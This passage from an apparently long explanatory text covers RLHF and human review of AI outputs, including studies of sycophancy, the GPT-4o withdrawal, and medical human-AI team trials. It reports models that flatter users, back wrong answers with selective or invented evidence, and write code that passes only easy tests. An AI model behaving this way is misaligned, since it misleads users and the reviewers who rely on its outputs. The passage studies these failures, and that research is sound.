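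The experiments also showed that people need to keep giving feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting choices early, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. Its reward model had been trained only on the program's clumsy early play, which contained too little information about winning.

OpenAI later used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into one that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking is efficient because putting nine answers in order gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage of training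 used another 31,000 requests and no new labels.

The contractors agreed with each other on 73% of choices. If every pair had a right choice, two equally reliable people who agreed that often would each be right about 84% of the time, by the formula that gave Anna's accuracy in the letter-sorting example. But some of the contractors' disagreement was surely a matter of taste.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3. The feedback also reduced some errors. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the feedback did little to correct bias, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social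 bias.

Developers have since simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists three techniques that use people's preferences without a separate reward model. One, direct preference optimisation, puts the language model's own probabilities into the preference formula, so training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a judgement of whether a single answer was desirable, which is what a thumbs-up button collects. These techniques reduce computing and effort but still depend on the quality of people's judgements.

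### Confident and agreeable answers

A rater can quickly see whether an answer is fluent and friendly, but checking whether it is true takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers overall and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did.

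The researchers then had models answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Training on such ratings could reward a model as much for sounding sure as for being right. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF and was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

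Raters may also reward agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

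To find out whether ratings could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human choices from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, though no single feature changed them by more than about 6 percentage points.

Researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who saw the same kinds of answers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had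 no internet access and found the wrong answers convincing. They weren't choosing flattery, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

#### How strong the preference is

A newer study suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weaker and less general than these examples imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, had an AI grader score how far each answer in three sets of human choices agreed with the user:

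| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, from crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers was often harmless because the user was right. When a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the people in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that ratings do not uniformly encourage flattery. But they analysed choices without training any models on them, and training can enlarge a small preference.

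For example, suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers that differ only in how far they agree with the user. Leaving ties aside, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35 under the preference formula. If training continues until the reward minus the penalty is as high as possible, the odds of the agreeable answer become e^(0.35/β) to 1. With β at 1, the model gives that answer 59% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With β at 0.1, it does so about 97% of the time. Real training rewards many other qualities and rarely runs to that limit, so 97% is not a realistic forecast, but a small preference in the ratings can still become a much larger one in the model.

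#### Mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

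RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often and accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | Rise in wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, choices from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Reading, human ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
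| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

In the middle row, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. This means that d, the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong output in the break-even condition, fell from 0.59 to 0.35. After training, people misjudged 58.5% of that model's answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

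The trained reading models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Training reinforced these behaviours, which nobody had intended, because they earned higher rewards.

The models were small, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers each, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward only imitated human judgement. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually tried a few easy tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest. This matched people's verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other. Within those limits, the experiment shows that feedback used as training data can make errors harder for people to catch. If the loan officer chooses letters that sound convincing, she may train the model to write mistakes she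 is less likely to notice.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Unlike the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment, a user who clicks thumbs-up after an argument with ChatGPT is often judging a response to their own opinion.

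Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm their impression, and it released the update. Because the company used popularity both to train the model and to check it, the check had the same flaw as the training.

It is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the clicks, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, which can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that all of them inappropriately agreed more often when a question followed a short profile of the invented user asking it. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else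 made little difference. Better ratings alone would not remove this source of agreement.

### Whose preferences the model learns

The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent two groups who want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt refusal letters and 40% prefer gentle ones. By the same calculation as for the agreeable answers, with β at 0.1, a model that starts out writing half of its letters each way could end up writing blunt ones 98% of the time. The minority's preference would nearly disappear from the letters, even though the ratings recorded it accurately.

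The choice of raters therefore matters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. The researchers also influenced the results by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a chat room. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had let in from a waiting list. That list began with OpenAI's own employees, which tilted the group towards people those employees knew. More than 96% of the data was in English.

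The instructions could have unintended effects. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that were honest about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

The company checked whether its results depended on the particular people it had hired. A second group of contractors, whose choices it had not used for training, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by people they had learned from and 70% of those made by new people. But both groups came from the same hiring firms, so these results are weak evidence about people who would never take such a job.

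Because of cost, most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the data could not show where people disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them. As with the bank's refusals, someone has to decide what is fair, and more votes from the same kinds of people won't settle that. But the Community Alignment results suggest that a different pool of raters, with different instructions, can reward different behaviour.

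### AI judges with written rules

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers have handed some of the rating to AI models. In late 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written list of principles to choose between answers. These choices replace a person's in training a reward model. Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, according to Sharma and colleagues.

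AI judges can be cheap and fairly accurate. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, a language model labelled nearly seven times as many comments as people had, for about a tenth of the money. In the Meta study, an AI grader judged whether answers agreed with a user inappropriately, and it matched the majority of three researchers on 275 of 299 answers, or 92%. It did about as well on another 99 cases that five experts had decided together. Those figures are well above the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, but the contractors had to decide which answer was better overall, while the grader applied detailed definitions.

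When an AI judges answers, people influence it through the rules it follows rather than through individual choices, and a rule can contain the same bias as a rater. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 of the thousands of values that models express in conversation, such as supportiveness and empathy, choosing ones that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write a scoring guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

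They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge that followed these guides, and other copies with guides that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 rounds of training, the first set of models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average and the second set 36.9%, a gap that had been 0.3 percentage points after ten rounds. The first set agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, but when the researchers tried 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

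Three points is a modest effect, given that the researchers selected the guides to show an effect. A written rule also has an advantage over a crowd of raters because anyone can read it. A reviewer could find and delete the sentence about contentious corrections in minutes, whereas it took statistical analysis of thousands of choices to detect the crowdworkers' preference for agreement.

### Answers that a program can check

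For some tasks, developers don't need people's opinions. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see if it passes a set of tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, relied heavily on such checks to train its R1 model, which it released in January 2025.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of a program and two of them pass the tests. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training rule subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, here 0.43. The two that passed end up with 1.73 and the six that failed with −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the two that passed. The reward depends on the tests rather than on a person's approval, so the model can't raise it through flattery.

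But the check is only as good as the tests. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program earned the full reward by passing the two easiest tests, although each problem had 34 on average. The model learned to write programs that passed the easy tests but were still wrong. A thorough set of tests would have made this much harder, and someone has to write and check those tests. People also have to judge qualities that no program can test, such as whether a refusal letter is kind.

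### Experts and their errors

As models improved, ordinary raters became less able to judge their answers, so developers began to pay specialists. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 doctors write the criteria for good answers, and a language model applied them. This saves the doctors time because each criterion, once written, can be used to score any number of answers.

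Specialists make mistakes too, and some of their mistakes have stayed in widely used benchmarks for years. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with tests that decide whether a solution works. It is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid software developers in 2024 to screen out faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 have no faults.

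The auditors used the models' repeated failures to decide where to look, much as disagreements between a model's predictions and the existing labels exposed errors in ImageNet. This method finds tests that are too strict, because models keep failing them, but it misses tests so lax that a wrong solution passes.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians, also contained errors. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The problems are so difficult that few people could check an answer key by solving them again.

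Both collections are for measuring models, but the same kind of mistake would do more harm in training. A model that solved a problem correctly would get a reward of 0 if the test was wrong, and training would make it less likely to write that solution again.

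## From 2018: checking models that match or beat their reviewers

Reviewers with more ordinary jobs than checking FrontierMath answers now face a milder form of the same difficulty, because some of the models they check are right more often than they are. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* describes a Harvard study in which doctors and OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed 76 emergency patients from the notes available on arrival. The model was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50 to 55%. The model couldn't see the patients, which would have put it at a disadvantage on a real ward, but o1 dates from 2024 and newer models are stronger.

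By the break-even condition, a doctor can still improve on this model if she is a little more than twice as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one. To do that, she needs some idea of which diagnoses are wrong. Alternatively, the system could predict which cases she will get right and send her only those.

### Learned hand-over rules

Chow's rule sends a case to a person when the machine's confidence is too low, and treats the person as equally reliable on every case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel dropped that assumption with a method they called learning to defer. Their system learns from past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer. Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over, so it learns to keep a hard case if the person would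 probably do worse.

Suppose the bank knows how often its model and its loan officer are right about four kinds of application:

| Applicants | Number | Model right | Officer right | Chow's rule at 90% | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 600 | 97% | 96% | Model | Model |
| Self-employed | 200 | 80% | 70% | Officer | Model |
| Back from parental leave | 100 | 85% | 95% | Officer | Officer |
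| Paid from abroad | 100 | 92% | 99% | Model | Officer |

The model alone gets 919 of the 1,000 right, and the officer alone gets 910. Chow's rule gets 909, slightly worse than either, because it sends the officer the self-employed applicants, whom she judges badly. The learned rule gets 936 and sends her 200 files instead of 300.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train such a rule in a single network in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "hand over", and all the outputs add up to 1. Write q for the output on the right answer and h for the output on handing over. The loss on a training case is

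−ln(q) if the person was wrong, and −ln(q) − ln(h) if the person was right

For one kind of application, let p(y) be the probability that answer y is right and m the probability that the officer is right. The average loss is smallest when the network outputs p(y)/(1 + m) for each answer and m/(1 + m) for handing over. The network chooses the largest output, so it hands the case over when m is larger than every p(y), meaning that the officer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If refusal is right for 80% of self-employed applicants, approval is right for 20%, and the officer is right 70% of the time, the outputs are 0.47 for refusal, 0.12 for approval and 0.41 for handing over, so the network keeps the case and refuses the application.

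The method needs a record of the officer's decisions alongside the right answers, which nobody has for refused loans. A rule trained on one officer may also work poorly for her successor. Her accuracy may change once the rule is in use, because she will see a different mix of files. Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, which don't get tired or out of practice.

### Different mistakes, and knowing whose answer to take

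With the learned rule, the bank achieves complementarity, meaning that person and machine together do better than either would alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose answer to use.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 80%. If the person also makes every mistake the machine makes, no way of combining their answers can beat 90%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 98% of the time. They are both right on 72% of questions and disagree on 26%, and the machine is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. So whoever settles the disagreements has to choose correctly more than 69% of the time to beat the machine. If the machine improves to 98% and the person stays at 80%, that threshold rises to 92%.

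Doctors and AI systems make some of the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, so those who saw it would often have made the same mistake anyway. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

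The assistant did help overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. But the doctors without it also had no reference materials, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Disagreements between a person and a machine can be easier to settle when the machine is less confident in its wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how likely they were to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. When this likelihood was higher, people were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the adviser's. By the study's estimate, raising it from 60% to 80% would improve the pair's result, relative to the better of the two alone, by about 4 percentage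 points.

Explanations can help too, depending on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its reasoning step by step scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5 points, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5. Either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

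The ranked list also misled radiologists most. When its top diagnosis and the explanation for it were both wrong, they gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format. Still, listing plausible alternatives, which looks like good medical practice, seems to have made a wrong answer more persuasive here.

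### How often teams beat both

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scores could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

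*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the results as losses for teams on decisions and gains on creating content. Teams usually beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who judge the cases better than the AI are also better at deciding whose answer to use. The finding weakens the case for using people to catch errors, because as models improve, adding a person lowers accuracy on more tasks.

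The average may understate how well people work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it was not clearly negative when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and argues that their designs paid too little attention to human learning. Volunteers in a short experiment cannot learn where a model is weak the way a loan officer can over years of finding out which loans went bad.

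A larger update gave much the same result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% compare people with and without AI, so they can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

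Medicine shows the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a hospital consultant, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. The piece doesn't name the analysis, but it appears to be a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes that meta-analysis in similar terms, saying that AI generally helped clinicians but that teams exceeded both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. The seven-point gain is good news for a hospital that wants its doctors to do better, but the share of teams that beat both matters more if the hospital is deciding whether the AI needs a doctor to check it.

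Three randomised trials of language models compared all the options. Sánchez reviews the one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 American physicians worked through complex written cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a trial on kidney disease and gives the results of another by Everett and colleagues:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
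|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Nephrology, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In each trial, doctors using AI scored lower than the AI alone. AI assistance closed about half of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI in the nephrology trial, between half and two-thirds in Everett's trial, and almost none in Goh's. Doctors in the nephrology trial seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one, so most of their shortfall came from not taking good advice.

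Radiologists have also discounted good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, which the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar presented at the meeting. The AI outperformed 78% of them by one measure of accuracy, but AI assistance didn't improve their average accuracy. They gave its output too little weight, which means their f in the break-even condition was too high.

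### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite failure, in which a doctor follows wrong advice. They usually study it by deliberately adding errors to the advice.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the radiologists chose the correct rating this often:

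| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the system's suggestion was wrong, and they departed from nearly a fifth of its correct suggestions. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, their overall accuracy works out to about 71%, barely above the 70% they would have got by accepting every suggestion. For the least experienced group, it works out to about 62%. If the system had been right 95% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the most experienced group would have scored only about 80%.

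A trial published in *NEJM AI* tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult sound suggestions from a language model, while the other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. LaPresse reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and that doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger ones. The mammography result was the opposite, so experience may protect people only on some tasks. The course did not stop bad advice from lowering accuracy, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether training helps.

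#### Learning from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would use evidence that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

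| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Drug useless: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which would mean six or seven fewer recoveries, compared with one or two fewer in the other group. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, but the physicians still rated it as fairly effective.

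The physicians' own treatment choices made it harder for them to judge how well the drug worked. A physician who treats nearly everyone in one group sees many recoveries after treatment and has few untreated patients to compare them with. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients rated it as more effective for them. Similarly, if a model's advice helps determine which outcomes a reviewer sees, those outcomes alone may not teach her where the model is weak, which is the learning *Fostering human learning* aims for.

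The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the labels and the recoveries, so trusting a label at first was reasonable. They all saw labels from an AI, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a colleague's labels would have had the same effect. They might well have, because in an experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

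#### Artificial error rates

In these studies, as in the older simulator experiments, the overall loss depends on how many errors the researchers plant. In the *NEJM AI* trial, accuracy differed by 11.6 percentage points when half of the cases contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the cases without errors, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 points in the other half. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the same doctors would lose just over one point overall, and good advice in the other cases could easily make up for that.

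That assumes rare errors are as easy to spot as common ones, but the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues cast doubt on this. A planted error may also be easier or harder to notice than one the model makes itself. The studies by Cusacovich and Spitzer avoided this second problem by using the systems' own mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to make the doctor commit to an answer before she sees the model's. She then has to examine the case herself, and the model's advice cannot shape her first impression.

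Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with a system that got steadily worse. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, though 37.5% were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Everyone was told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it got 90% of the first ten sounds right, then 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the picture on the screen also didn't match the sound, another sign of a malfunction.

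Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, at 90%. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

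Judging first did not help. In the last block, when the AI's advice was always wrong, people who judged before seeing it were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw it first. The unaided answers of those who judged first had not got worse over the experiment. There were only two possible answers, so whenever they switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves instead of the machine. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Someone who commits to an answer and then learns that a 96% accurate system disagrees has good reason to think they are wrong, and after several such disagreements may conclude that they are bad at the task. This explanation is tentative, and the gap between the groups is imprecise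 because there were only ten sounds per block and 24 people per group. A system that suddenly becomes wrong every time is also an extreme case. Still, the result is evidence that making people judge first is not a sufficient safeguard.

The order can affect the AI as well. Flash's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη παίρνει καλύτερες αποφάσεις από τους γιατρούς*, a Greek news report on research at Stanford, reports that doctors made better decisions when a chatbot gave its assessment first. When the doctor went first, the chatbot often moved towards the doctor's view, so the doctor did not get an independent second opinion. A designer can prevent this by hiding the doctor's answer from the model.

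Having clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer remains useful for measurement, because it records what each would have answered unaided. All seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) use this design. Judging first may also keep doctors practiced at making their own judgments, though it takes some extra time per case.

### The Swedish mammography trial

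In all of these experiments, a doctor reviewed the AI's answer on every case. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, AI instead helped determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this system or to Sweden's usual practice, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. A person still read every mammogram, but the average was little more than one reading per woman instead of two, which cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

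Sánchez gives the latest results, which include cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, known as interval cancers:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

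Interval cancers show what screening missed, so there would have been more of them if the AI had given dangerous cancers low scores and the single radiologist had missed them too. The rate was slightly lower with AI than with double reading. The difference could be due to chance, as the true figure could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were large or advanced (38 compared with 48).

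An AI's mistakes can lead readers to miss cancers they would otherwise catch. In an eye-tracking study of cancers that an AI had missed, ten British screening readers caught 71% without the AI's prompts and only 39% with them. The readers in MASAI were exposed to the same influence whenever they saw a low score. The eye-tracking study deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, whereas MASAI measured the outcome in ordinary screening.

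In the trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need, and it tested only one AI system in one country.

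MASAI shows that one or two radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it. It cannot show complementarity, because no group had the AI reading alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of using AI to choose the number of readers from the benefit of giving radiologists its scores and marks. Computer-aided detection software in the 2000s also marked suspicious areas, without any clear gain in ordinary clinics. But its marks were far less accurate, so better software may explain as much of the difference in results as the new division of labour.

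*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term results on a task rather than what happened to patients. The two can differ. According to Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses in a 2026 trial in Kenya but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

### Splitting, second readings and full review

#### Splitting cases

Some of the better evidence supports dividing the work between people and AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work by case. The AI would read the images it is confident about, and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In his study, the AI's advice helped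 most when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

This goes further than MASAI, since no doctor would look at the confident cases. Nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes, as happened at the postal service. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) raises much the same objection as Bainbridge, that automating the easy cases leaves doctors with the hardest ones while their skill fades. The paper argues this without an experiment of its own.

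There is some evidence for such a loss. Four Polish centres introduced AI that flags possible growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they still did without AI. Differences in patients or season may explain part of the fall. If the loss is real, a hand-over rule trained on doctors' old results would overestimate how well they now perform without AI.

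#### Independent second readings

The heart-sound experiment asked people for an independent answer and then let them abandon it. In independent double reading, both answers go on record and somebody else settles the disagreements. Suppose again that the machine is right 90% of the time, the person 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If a third reader settles the 26% of cases on which they disagree and is right on 80% of those, overall accuracy is

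0.72 + 0.26 × 0.8 ≈ 93%

That beats the machine alone, but it requires one full human reading per case and a second on about a quarter of them. The gain disappears if the third reader is right on fewer than 69% of the disagreements, which is possible because those are likely to be the difficult cases. It also shrinks if all three tend to miss the same things. If the machine were 98% accurate, a third reader who was right 80% of the time would lower the overall accuracy to about 95%.

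Which of these arrangements works better is not settled. Liu and colleagues found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when cases passed from one to the other. But that is little evidence about a design in which a third person decides.

#### Reviewing every output

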